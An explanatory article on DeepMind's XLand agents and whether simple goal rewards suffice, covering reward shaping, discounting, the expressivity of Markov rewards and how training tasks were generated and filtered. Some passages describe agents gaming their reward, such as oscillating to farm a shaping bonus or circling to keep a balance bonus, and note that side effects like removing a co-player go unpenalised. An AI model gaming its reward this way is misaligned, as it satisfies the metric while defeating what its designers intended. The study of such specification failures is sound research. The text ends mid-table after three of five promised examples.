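# DeepMind's XLand experiments: were simple goal rewards enough in a rich environment?

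## The question and the experiment in outline

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to train software agents on a very large number of different games. A program generates both the games and the landscapes where agents play them. Every game uses the same rule, the goal reward, which gives a player 1 point at each timestep when its stated goal holds and 0 otherwise. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the world and a first agent. In 2023, a second DeepMind team introduced a successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA).

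The 2021 agent learned without human demonstrations and scored in games it had never played during training. XLand therefore bears on a long-running question in machine learning, whether a simple reward is enough to produce broad ability in an environment rich enough to require it. But the agent did not learn from the goal reward alone. DeepMind's researchers also filtered the tasks, gave a temporary reward for exploring, had new agents imitate older ones, replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and built a neural network around the structure of the goals.

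### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each timestep, an agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In XLand, the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

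In a simple XLand game, the player's goal might be to be near a purple sphere. The player observes a first-person picture of the world, its goal, and some readings about whether it is holding an object. Each episode, or round of play, lasts 900 timesteps, which is two minutes at normal speed. The player earns one point for each timestep it spends near the sphere, so if it arrives at timestep 300 and stays, it collects about 600 points. The training algorithm uses these points to adjust the player's network, but the player doesn't observe them and has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

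The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. In XLand the return is γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀, where r₁ is the reward at the first timestep, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it were 0.99, for example, a point 100 timesteps away would count for about 0.37 of a point, and a point 500 timesteps away for less than 0.01. A lower discount makes the agent favour earlier rewards more strongly. Because chance affects what happens in an episode, the agent learns to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

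This scheme has a well-known weakness at the start of training. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and learns by comparing its attempts. If one attempt in ten earns some reward, the algorithm can strengthen whatever the agent did differently in that attempt. But if every attempt earns 0, the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and it can cause this problem even when it describes success correctly.

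Stooke and colleagues showed the effect by training a fresh agent on each of a number of hand-written XLand tasks for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing. In most of the tasks, the fresh agent never earned a point. They then gave the same 30 minutes to an agent that had already been through the full XLand training. It averaged 77% of the 900-point ceiling, against 9% for the fresh agents. The experienced agent had billions more steps of training in total, but the reward in each task was the same for both, and the difference was that the experienced agent already behaved in ways that sometimes earned it.

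Reward shaping is the usual remedy. The designer adds rewards for intermediate steps, such as a small bonus whenever the player moves closer to the purple sphere, so that even a clumsy player gets some signal about which moves help. The danger is that the agent maximises whatever the designer rewards. A player can collect this bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth, without ever reaching the sphere. The designer can prevent this by deducting the same amount for each step away. But if the sphere sits on a ledge and the only ramp is behind the player, the bonus draws the player to the foot of the wall, and it has to lose points to turn round. Shaping builds the designer's idea of how to reach the goal into the reward, and that idea can be wrong.

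### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough". Its central hypothesis is that an agent's intelligence, and every ability that belongs to it, can be explained as a means of getting as much reward as possible from its environment. Silver and his co-authors applied this to knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote the hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough* and dispute part of it.

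The argument depends heavily on the environment. One example is a squirrel, whose reward might be survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain. None of these rewards is defined in terms of memory or perception, but to survive a winter a squirrel has to tell good food from bad, store it, find it again and avoid predators. On this view, a designer need not reward each ability separately, because a demanding enough environment makes all of them useful for obtaining a single reward.

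*Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay in TechTalks, summed up the hypothesis as the claim that simple rewards are all an agent needs in a rich environment, and dismissed it as too vague to mean much. According to the essay, Silver and his co-authors repeat that reward is enough instead of offering specific evidence. Vamplew and colleagues accept the hypothesis for some abilities, including imitation, but deny that a single number can represent several conflicting objectives. They add that building a general AI on such a reward would be unsafe even if it worked. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further and lists imitation, learning and language among the things that reward maximisation fails to explain. The critics therefore disagree about where the hypothesis fails, which gives some support to the charge of vagueness.

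Silver and Sutton, two of the four authors, have since restated the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world and less from human data. They repeat that a single reward signal may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complex environment may often require many different skills. They word the claim cautiously ("may", "often") and make it conditional on the agent's training having "optimised" the signal "with great effectiveness".

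Silver and Sutton also concede that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not, on the face of it, look like a general-purpose AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number. For a user who asks to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction would then correct the network over time. They note that the original hypothesis may also cover rewards based on human feedback. That makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, since very few training methods would then fall outside it.

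### XLand and its two agents

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is the starting layout of floors at several heights, ramps between them, objects in four shapes and three colours, and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that can either freeze an object for 5 seconds or remove an object or player for 3 seconds. The game gives each player a goal, which the generator builds from true-or-false statements about the world, called predicates, such as "the purple sphere is near me". The other players, or co-players, follow fixed policies. Small changes in any of these parts can change what a good player has to do. If the purple sphere starts next to the player, standing still is enough. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search, and in a maze it has to remember where it has been. If the sphere is rolling down a slope, the player has to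 catch it or freeze it, and a co-player with the same goal may carry it off first. Stooke and colleagues use this example to explain why they vary worlds and games together. It also illustrates the argument from rich environments, because the same reward requires more skills as the situations vary.

The 2021 agent trained on such tasks in five rounds, or generations, and the researchers then tested it on tasks they had kept out of training. It earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could have solved. Its successor, AdA, appeared in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team. The team added rules to the world that replace certain objects with others when they meet a stated condition. The player often cannot see these rules in full and has to discover them by experiment, over several attempts at the same task. The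 new version offers more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA learned to work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. Its designers kept the goal reward, a form of task selection and a teacher, but dropped the shaping rewards and the population-based training (copying stronger agents over weaker ones) that had helped the 2021 agent. The two agents are useful to compare because they had much the same reward but different help in training.

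According to DeepMind's own announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the agents played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. At 900 steps to a two-minute episode, that is more than 800 years of play at normal speed and an average of about 65 episodes per task. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals of moderate length allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, so the agents saw only a tiny fraction of what XLand can produce. Their success on unseen games therefore cannot come from having already played most of them.

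### What XLand can be evidence for

Stooke and colleagues' stated aim was to train agents that are competent across a whole space of tasks, and they place the work among studies of multi-agent learning, generated environments and automatic curricula. They do not present it as a test of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and they do not cite "Reward is enough". The closest visible link is in the acknowledgements, where they thank Satinder Singh, one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, for supporting the project. Silver and Sutton also do not mention XLand when they list what reinforcement learning had achieved in simulators, from backgammon to the racing game Gran Turismo.

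Treating XLand as a test of whether simple rewards are enough is an interpretation, and the fit is imperfect. According to Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and his co-authors explain generalisation in terms of an agent that continually interacts with a single complex environment. XLand instead divides experience into two-minute episodes and gives the agent a new goal in each new task. Still, it is one of the few experiments that combine a reward about as simple as possible, an enormous variety of tasks, and a record of what extra help the agent had and what happened when the researchers removed parts of it.

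The question of whether the goal reward was "enough" runs together three claims, and the evidence may support one of them without the others.

One claim is that a reward can express the goal. The reward hypothesis, an older idea in the field, holds that everything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. XLand raises the narrower question of whether a reward of 1 point per timestep captures what the designers wanted from a player. Rewarding a player for being near the purple sphere covers reaching it and staying there, but not how to treat a co-player who stands in the way.

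A separate claim is that an untrained agent can learn the goal from the reward alone. The fresh agents that never scored in 30 minutes give some reason to doubt this, though a short run on a single task proves little about long training on many. Removing the extra help one piece at a time is a better test. If agents then failed to learn, that would be stronger evidence against the learning methods of 2021 than against the hypothesis, since Silver and Sutton make it conditional on effective optimisation and expect better exploration methods to come.

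The most ambitious claim is that a wide range of tasks replaces other design work. A good argument for this is that a wide range includes easy tasks, where a beginner can score by luck and learn skills that may carry over to harder ones. Nobody then has to design a bonus for every intermediate step. But Stooke and colleagues point out that in such a large space, many tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a given agent anything. Somebody then has to decide how to pick the useful ones. That decision is an implicit specification if it affects what the trained agent aims at or takes for granted, even though it isn't in the reward function. The range of tasks may also be an implicit specification, because people wrote the generator and chose which worlds and goals it could produce.

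## Formal analysis: what the goal reward states and leaves open

The goal reward is simple enough to write out in full. Writing it out shows exactly what a player must do to earn it, leaving aside the extra help given in training.

### The goal language

Every predicate applies one of four relations to two things in the world. Stooke and colleagues define the relations as follows:

- Near: the two things are at most 1 metre apart, measured roughly between their surfaces. For scale, a player is 1.65 metres tall.
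- On: an object or player is touching the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
- See: if the first thing is a player, the second would appear in its field of view. If neither is a player, a straight line between their centres is unobstructed.
- Hold: a player is holding an object with its beam. Two players can hold the same object at once.

The predicates describe nine objects (cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple and yellow), two players ("me" and "opponent") and six floor colours. "Opponent" covers any co-player, even one with the same goal. There are 212 predicates: 18 for hold, 54 for near, 74 for see and 66 for on. The worlds also contain slabs, but goals never involve them. No predicate covers one player being near another, so "stay close to the other player" is not a possible goal.

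A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all hold at once. A goal can also require a predicate to be false. One example from Stooke and colleagues has two options. The player can hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or it can be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. The reward is

r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

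where s is the state of the simulated world at that timestep, and φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if the player meets requirement j of option i and 0 if not. The minimum is 1 only if every requirement in the option is met, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. Suppose the player is near the yellow sphere and sees an empty-handed opponent, but holds nothing itself. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0, the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, and the reward is 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the reward drops to 0, although the player has done nothing differently.

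Options of this kind can express any true-or-false combination of the 212 predicates. But the goals in the test set have at most three options, each with at most three predicates, and the training goals come from a similar generator.

The designers also had to set exact thresholds for vague words such as "near". A player earns a full point at 0.99 metres from the sphere but nothing at 1.01 metres. The agent receives its goal as a coded table without these definitions, so it has to learn what "near" means from the rewards in training.

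### The return over an episode

The discount in the 2021 experiments was 0.99. Suppose a player satisfies its goal at step 100 of the 900 and keeps it satisfied to the end. It earns a point on each of 801 steps, so its undiscounted return is 801. Its discounted return is

0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁰¹ + … + 0.99⁹⁰⁰ = (0.99¹⁰⁰ − 0.99⁹⁰¹) / 0.01 ≈ 36.6

The highest possible discounted return is about 99, so the player gets 89% of the maximum by one measure and 37% by the other. The two measures can also rank players differently:

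| What the player does | Undiscounted return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the goal from step 1 to the end | 900 | 99.0 |
| Satisfies it from step 10, then loses it for good after 60 steps | 60 | 41.0 |
| Satisfies it from step 100 to the end | 801 | 36.6 |

The training algorithm therefore favours a player that succeeds early but briefly over one that succeeds later but for longer. Stooke and colleagues report undiscounted returns. Their final agent averaged 585 on the hand-written tasks, whereas a discounted return could not exceed 99. The difference matters in tasks where lasting success takes longer to prepare, for example if the player has to wedge a rolling sphere in a corner to keep it still. In many other tasks, a player that succeeds early can also keep succeeding.

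A discount below 1 is standard, partly because it is hard to work out which action deserves credit for a distant reward. The discount is also an implicit specification that is easy to overlook. It is not part of the reward function, but it puts most of the weight on rewards in the next hundred steps or so, which is about 13 seconds of play.

### What the simulator knows and the agent does not

The simulator computes the reward from its own record of every position, orientation and velocity. The agent has much less information. It sees the world as an image of only 72 by 96 pixels, and its observations don't include the reward. During training, a part of the network that predicts future reward does receive the reward from the previous step, which Stooke and colleagues found made learning faster. Only the training algorithm uses that part, and the part that chooses actions never receives the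 reward.

A player whose goal is to get the black cube onto the blue floor can't gain points by arranging a misleading view, because the simulator checks the cube and the floor directly. But the player can earn or lose points without knowing it. If it leaves the cube on the blue floor and walks away, it keeps scoring until a co-player moves the cube, and it isn't told when that happens.

In this arrangement, "learning from reward" means using reward to learn what the coded goals mean. During training, the agent therefore has two sources of information about its task, the coded goal and the reward. After training, it can play without any reward, and it works out what to do in a new game from the coded goal.

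### Exploration difficulty

Stooke and colleagues measure how hard a game is to stumble into with a quantity they call exploration difficulty. A predicate state is one combination of true and false values for the predicates in a game. The exploration difficulty is

κ = (number of predicate states in which no player scores) / (number of all predicate states)

Three predicates have 2³ = 8 predicate states. A goal that requires all three to be true gives reward in only one of them, so κ is 7/8. If each predicate were true half the time, independently of the others, a player acting at random would get the reward on one step in eight.

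A goal can be much harder to meet by chance in physical space. Suppose the goal is to have the black cube near the purple cube, the yellow sphere near the purple pyramid, and the black sphere near the yellow pyramid. If the six objects are treated as points and scattered at random over a floor 20 metres square, the chance that a given pair ends up within 1 metre is the area of a circle of radius 1 metre divided by the area of the floor, or π/400, which is about 0.8%. The chance for all three pairs is about one in two million. The reverse goal, that none of the three pairs be near each other, is just as hard by the formal measure, with κ again at 7/8, but random scattering satisfies it about 98% of the time.

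Exploration difficulty, κ, is therefore a poor guide to how often a beginner will score. Stooke and colleagues make a similar point about a puzzle with three cubes, where rewarding arrangements are far rarer among physical states than among predicate states. Also, when κ is calculated for a whole game, a state counts as rewarding if any player scores in it. In hide and seek, κ is 0 because either the seeker or the hider is always scoring, even though a seeker that can't find anyone gets no reward.

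Reward is rare partly because the formula takes a minimum. A player that has brought two of the three pairs together gets the same reward as one that has done nothing.

### What the language cannot express directly

The reward depends only on the present state of the world, which holds no record of the past. A goal therefore cannot specify an order of events, such as "touch the black cube, then the purple one", or refer to an earlier state, as in "put the sphere back where it was". It also cannot specify that a player visit a place once, because the player keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays there.

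The goal reward also can't express degree. A player 10 centimetres from the sphere receives no more reward than one 90 centimetres away, and every option gives the same single point, so a goal can't make one option preferable to another. Stooke and colleagues ran into this limit when they built a version of Chicken, a game from game theory with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. They couldn't give a player 2 points, so they gave it two options it could satisfy where the original payoff is 2, and one where it is 1. This makes the better outcome easier to reach, but no more valuable per step.

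The reward does not penalize side effects unless the goal includes them. A player that has to reach a purple sphere loses no points for throwing other objects about or using its gadget to remove a co-player. The designers could add a requirement to each goal, but a requirement can only rule out states, and many side effects are events.

Some of these gaps have partial workarounds, since events can leave traces in the state. One of the hand-written tasks is a version of tag, but no predicate means "has been tagged", so the player scores whenever a co-player is not touching any of the floors. This is true of a co-player that has just vanished, but also of one that is falling off a ledge.

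### Which goals a reward can express at all

These gaps come from one particular goal language. Several researchers have asked what any reward could express, however its designers wrote it.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest situation and action. XLand's goal reward is one of these. Precup and Singh, who co-wrote the paper, also proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The paper describes a task by the behaviour a designer would accept. In the simplest version, a reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

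Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no such reward, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two situations, can take action A or B in each, and must use each action exactly once. The acceptable policies are A-then-B and B-then-A. If a reward makes both optimal, then A and B must be equally good in the first situation and equally good in the second. But then A-then-A and B-then-B are also optimal, which the task forbids. The reward fails because a Markov reward assigns value to the choice in each situation separately, while the task depends on the combination of choices.

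Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. They give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, as long as the reward can take any value. If the reward has to come from a fixed, finite set of values, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

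The impossibility result applies to XLand, where the reward is Markov and even more restricted than the proof requires. It does not show that any XLand goal is badly expressed. DeepMind's researchers generated their goals from a reward formula, so every goal they trained on was expressible, and they never had to translate a task into a reward. That translation would be difficult for someone who wanted a particular behaviour, such as reaching the sphere without bothering anyone, and needed a goal with rewards of only zero or one to produce it in thousands of different worlds.

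Vamplew and colleagues object instead to using a single number when several objectives conflict. The usual way to combine objectives is to give each a weight and add them up, but some reasonable compromises don't score highest under any weights. For example, if three available outcomes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives, then with any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided outcomes totals at least 5 and the balanced one totals 4. They add that a strict order of priority, where any gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second, cannot in general be reduced to a single number.

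The point about weights only partly applies to XLand, because the goal reward doesn't add predicates together. If a goal requires the player to be near two spheres at once, the player is rewarded only when it is near both. Partial success earns nothing, which makes rewards rare, as described above. The point about priorities applies more directly. A designer might want a player never to tag a co-player and, within that limit, to score as much as possible. XLand's reward has no penalties to discourage tagging. A penalty of 1,000 points would outweigh anything the player could earn in an undiscounted episode, so it would deter a tag that was certain to happen, but it would not deter an action with a 1% risk of one, because the expected penalty would be only 10 points.

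Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that has observed only one reward signal has no basis for adapting when its goal changes. XLand largely avoids this problem by giving the agent its goal as an input and changing that goal from task to task. This is a reasonable solution, but it means that XLand's success with new goals is not evidence of what an agent could do with a reward alone.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough to express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

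- Completeness: for any two prospects, the goal either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the goal ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both A and B, with the same probability, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

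These four guarantee that a number can represent the value of a whole history, but the reward for each step may then depend on everything that came before it. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same step t in front of two histories, A and B, must multiply the difference in value between them by a discount γ(t) that depends only on that step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

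Here u is the value of a history. A Markov reward and a discount can express a preference if and only if the preference meets all five conditions.

Goals that depend on the order of events can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a designer wants the player to hold the purple sphere, but only after touching the black cube. Let A be a history in which the player holds the sphere and B one in which it doesn't, with no contact with the cube in either. The designer is indifferent between them, so the right-hand side is 0. If we add a step to the start of both in which the player touches the cube, the designer prefers A, so the left-hand side is greater than 0 and no discount can balance the equation. The designer could fix this by adding a marker to the world that records whether the player has touched the cube, but XLand has no such marker.

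XLand's goals meet the five conditions by construction, because their value is already a discounted sum of Markov rewards, but the designers' aim for the agent as a whole does not. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability instead of narrow skill. They write that no single number can capture these aims. They count one agent as better than another only if it does at least as well at every rank they measure, from its worst tasks up to its median task, and strictly better at one or more. If one agent fails less often and the other has a higher median, neither is better and they are not equally good, which violates completeness. By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, no Markov reward could have expressed this overall aim, so the designers had to build it into the training in another way.

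### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles for a reward, defining the task and providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. The goal reward defines the task but gives little help in learning it. Shaping adds that help, but it may also change the task.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that is learning to ride a bicycle to a distant target and gets a bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the target risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

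Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, the discounted extra rewards almost all cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Their sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀. The final term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, and it is tiny in XLand anyway, because γⁿ is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. The extra rewards therefore add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change which policy is best.

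For the purple sphere, the potential could be minus the distance in metres. A step from 10 metres to 9 then earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Stepping back gives a reward of −0.90, or −0.89 after discounting, so the round trip earns about 0.20. Standing still for two steps at 10 metres also earns about 0.20 (0.10 + 0.099), so the player gains nothing by stepping back and forth instead.

Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Self reward-play, the exploration reward used for the 2021 agent, does not have this form, because it rewards the agent both for satisfying its goal and for undoing it.

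The guarantee covers only the best policy, which an agent in training hasn't found yet. A badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, according to Brown University's slides. Some learning algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward to these algorithms has the same effect as changing their initial estimates. The designer is giving the agent a first guess, which it can correct through experience.

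### A test for implicit specification

The same reasoning can sort the other additions to XLand's training, most of which are not rewards. Training aims to find the policy π that maximises the average return over the training tasks:

J(π) = Σₓ P(x) × V(π, x)

P(x) is the share of practice that goes to task x, and V(π, x) is the policy's expected return on that task. An addition can alter V, alter P, or leave both alone and alter only the search for the maximum. That gives three questions to ask of each one:

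- Does it change which behaviour is best for a given goal? A bonus for balancing does, and so does a lower discount.
- Does it change which goals the agent practises, and in which worlds? The task filter does.
- Does it only change how quickly the agent learns? Potential-based shaping is the clearest case.

An addition that changes the best behaviour is an implicit specification, unless the designers wrote it into the goal itself. The mix of practice tasks would not change the best behaviour if the agent could always tell which task it was in and its network could store the best behaviour for every task. The policy that maximised J would then be the best one in each task separately, whatever the shares P(x), as long as none of them was zero.

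None of these conditions holds in XLand. The agent sees its own goal but not its co-players' goals, and it sees only the part of the world in front of it. Suppose it stands at a fork with the purple sphere out of sight, and in 70% of its practice worlds the sphere is on the left. All else being equal, the best policy is to try the left first. If a different filter admits more worlds with the sphere on the right than on the left, the best policy is to try the right first, although the reward in each task is unchanged. The agent's assumption about where spheres are comes from the filter.

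Limited capacity has a similar effect. The agent uses one network of fixed size for every goal, and the network's memory consists of two layers of 256 units. When playing better on some goals means playing worse on others, the goals' shares in P determine which ones the agent plays worse.

Most goals also have a share of zero, because the agents trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible games. J places no requirement on behaviour for a goal that never came up in training. The agent's behaviour on such a goal depends on how its network generalises, which depends on the network's design and the goals it did practise, so two agents with identical training scores could behave quite differently on it.

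Even an addition that only speeds up learning can change the agent's final behavior. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, usually before the agent has found the best policy, so its early behavior may never be fully corrected. Many goals also have several best policies. A player that walks straight to the sphere may earn the same return as one that knocks a co-player's cube off a ledge on the way. The goal reward doesn't favor either policy, so which one the agent adopts may depend on what it happened to learn first or on the habits of a teacher it was imitating.

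## The documented design: how training tasks were generated and filtered

The task filter can only select from tasks that the generator proposes, so together they determine what an agent practises. In the process Stooke and colleagues describe, a program builds a world and a game and adds co-players. The agent and a random policy then play a few trial episodes, and the filter uses their scores to accept or reject the task.

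### Building a world

The generator fills an empty rectangular grid with flat floor tiles at six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces, using an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse. The algorithm picks a square, picks a tile for it at random, and updates the probabilities for the remaining squares so that neighbouring tiles will fit together. For example, a ramp that rises to the east needs a higher floor on its eastern side. When every square has a tile, the generator takes the largest connected stretch of exposed floor as the playable area. It also varies the lighting and the proportions of the tiles, and sometimes mirrors the layout to make it symmetrical.

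The next step places objects, using a small, fixed neural network. For each position, the network takes the coordinates, height and tile type, together with a random input, and outputs the probability that an object starts there. Positions outside the playable area have a probability of zero. The random input changes the pattern, so an object might tend to start on high floors in one world and near the walls in another. Each evaluation world contains 12 objects, one for each combination of shape and colour, and the training worlds are filled in a similar way.

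Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9 by 9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ different layouts, counting only those where a player can travel between any two points in at least half of the world and can't leave that region. DeepMind reports that the agents trained in only 4,000 worlds but on 700,000 games. That is about 175 games per world, so the variety in training came much more from the games than from the landscapes.

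The generator can also adjust a world to suit a game, so that every player, object and floor the game refers to is present and exposed in the playable area. This prevents some impossible tasks, such as a goal that involves a white floor in a world without one, but it doesn't guarantee that the player can succeed. For instance, a goal may require the co-player to hold a purple sphere, and changing the world can't make an unwilling co-player pick it up. A few percent of the test tasks were impossible, nearly all because they required the player to control a co-player in a similar way. In one other task, a rare physics error put the object out of reach.

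### Evolving harder worlds

To get worlds that are hard to find one's way around, the researchers trained a separate agent with one unchanging goal, to be near a particular yellow object, and let the worlds change as it improved. They call this world-agent co-evolution. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a single training world, an open room.
2. At regular intervals, it picks one of the training worlds at random and makes an altered copy.
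3. The agent plays 100 episodes in the copy without learning from them.
4. If the agent scores in at least one episode but in fewer than half, the copy joins the training worlds.
5. The program keeps checking the agent's last 100 episodes in each training world, and discards any world that no longer meets the same condition.

The lower limit can admit worlds where the agent almost always fails. If the agent has a 1% chance of scoring in each episode, the chance that it scores at least once in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The upper limit removes worlds that the agent has largely mastered. As the agent improved, the accepted worlds became more complex, with long routes, forks, hidden objects, and paths so thin that the agent easily fell off. Earlier methods that developed worlds and agents together, such as POET and PAIRED, needed more than one agent, while this method needs only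 one.

The researchers saved training worlds throughout the process and sampled them evenly by when they were created, which gave a range from simple to complex. They mirrored some of these worlds and moved the objects. They also added worlds with features that had rarely appeared, such as a single central island or a narrow, door-like gap between two areas. The range of difficulty reflects how hard it was for one agent, playing alone, to find an object. A world that was easy by this measure could still be a hard place to guard a cube or hide from a co-player.

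### Building a game

The simplest way to build a game is to choose six predicates at random and combine them at random into goals. Stooke and colleagues found that this almost never produces a game in which the players are completely opposed. They measure opposition with a quantity they call competitiveness:

competitiveness = (predicate states in which some players score but not all) / (predicate states in which at least one player scores)

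Suppose one player has to hold the yellow sphere and the other has to be near the yellow pyramid. These two predicates give four possible states. At least one player scores in three of them, and only one player scores in two of those three, so competitiveness is 2/3. It would be 0 if the players had the same goal, and it is 1 in hide and seek, where the hider and the seeker never score together. Two goals chosen at random usually concern different things, so some state nearly always satisfies both, and competitiveness is then below 1.

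A second measure, balance, is meant to capture whether one player has an easier goal than the other. It is based on the idea that an object's colour should hardly affect how hard a goal is. If one player has to get the purple sphere onto the blue floor and the other has to get the yellow sphere there, swapping purple and yellow in one goal makes the two goals identical, so the game counts as perfectly balanced. In general, balance is the highest cooperativeness (1 minus competitiveness) that any such recolouring can produce. It is calculated only from the goals, not the world, so a game can count as balanced even if one player starts much closer to its sphere.

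When the researchers generated 1,000 games at random, none had extreme values of competitiveness or balance, and the two measures were strongly correlated. They therefore used a local search, which improves a random game through small edits. The program sets a target for each measure, then picks one player's goal and tries several changes to it. It can add or remove a predicate, reverse one (so that "near" becomes "not near"), or copy an option from the other player's goal, either unchanged or reversed.

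Copying one player's goal and reversing it for the other is a quick way to create conflict. If one player scores when the purple sphere is on the blue floor, and the other gets the reverse of that goal, exactly one of them scores at every moment and competitiveness is 1. The program rates each edit by how much closer it brings the two measures to their targets, and counts only the smaller of the two gains. An edit that improves competitiveness but worsens balance therefore gets a negative rating. The program applies the best edit if its rating isn't negative, and repeats. It runs the search ten times and keeps the game closest to the targets, because some targets are impossible to hit. For instance, no game with a single predicate per player has a competitiveness of 0.25 and a balance of 0.75.

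The search is slow, so the program also makes new games by recolouring the objects in existing ones, which leaves both measures unchanged. To make a three-player game, it takes a two-player game and adds a third goal by mixing options from the first two and reversing some of the predicates.

The generator discards trivial games, in which the main player's goal is true in every predicate state or in none. For example, the goal "hold the black cube or don't hold the black cube" is always true. Every policy gets the same return in such a game, so an agent can't learn from it.

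For the evaluation games, the researchers divided the possible values of competitiveness and balance into ranges and took the same number of games from each. Within each range, they spread the games evenly over the numbers of options and predicates. They generated the proposals for training in a similar way, so the filter regularly received completely competitive games, which random sampling almost never produces.

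Finally, the program rejects any training world or game that matches one reserved for testing, as well as recoloured copies of test games. The test set has 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. A training game may still differ from a test game by only one predicate, so success on the test set shows that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers' hand-written tasks are a better guide to how it handles situations that the generator rarely or never produces.

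### The three filter tests

The agent and a control policy each play ten episodes of every proposed task. The control policy chooses its actions uniformly at random. Let R be the agent's return in an episode, counted in undiscounted points from 0 to 900, and let R₀ be the control policy's return. The filter accepts the task only if it passes all three tests:

- The agent is not already scoring high: Pr[R > h] < a
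- The agent reliably beats the random policy: Pr[R > R₀ + d] > b
- The random policy does poorly: average of R₀ < c

The filter estimates each probability as a share of the ten episodes. The first test removes tasks that are too easy for the agent. The second removes tasks that are too hard and tasks where the agent's actions make no real difference to its score. The third removes tasks that are easy for anyone.

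To illustrate the tests, Stooke and colleagues suggest h = 450, a = 0.1, d = 2, b = 0.9 and c = 5. With only ten episodes, the shares move in steps of 0.1. A share below 0.1 therefore requires that the agent never score above 450, and a share above 0.9 requires that it beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten episodes.

Here is how a filter with these values would treat five invented tasks:

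| Task | Agent's returns | Random policy's returns | Share above 450 | Share beating random by more than 2 | Random policy's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the purple sphere in a maze | 120 to 400 in all ten | 0 in all ten | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | Accepted |
| Stay off the blue floor | 900 in all ten | 840 to 880 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 860 | Rejected by the first and third tests |
| Reach a sphere at the end of a narrow ridge | 200 in three, 0 in seven | 0 in all ten | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Rejected by the second test |
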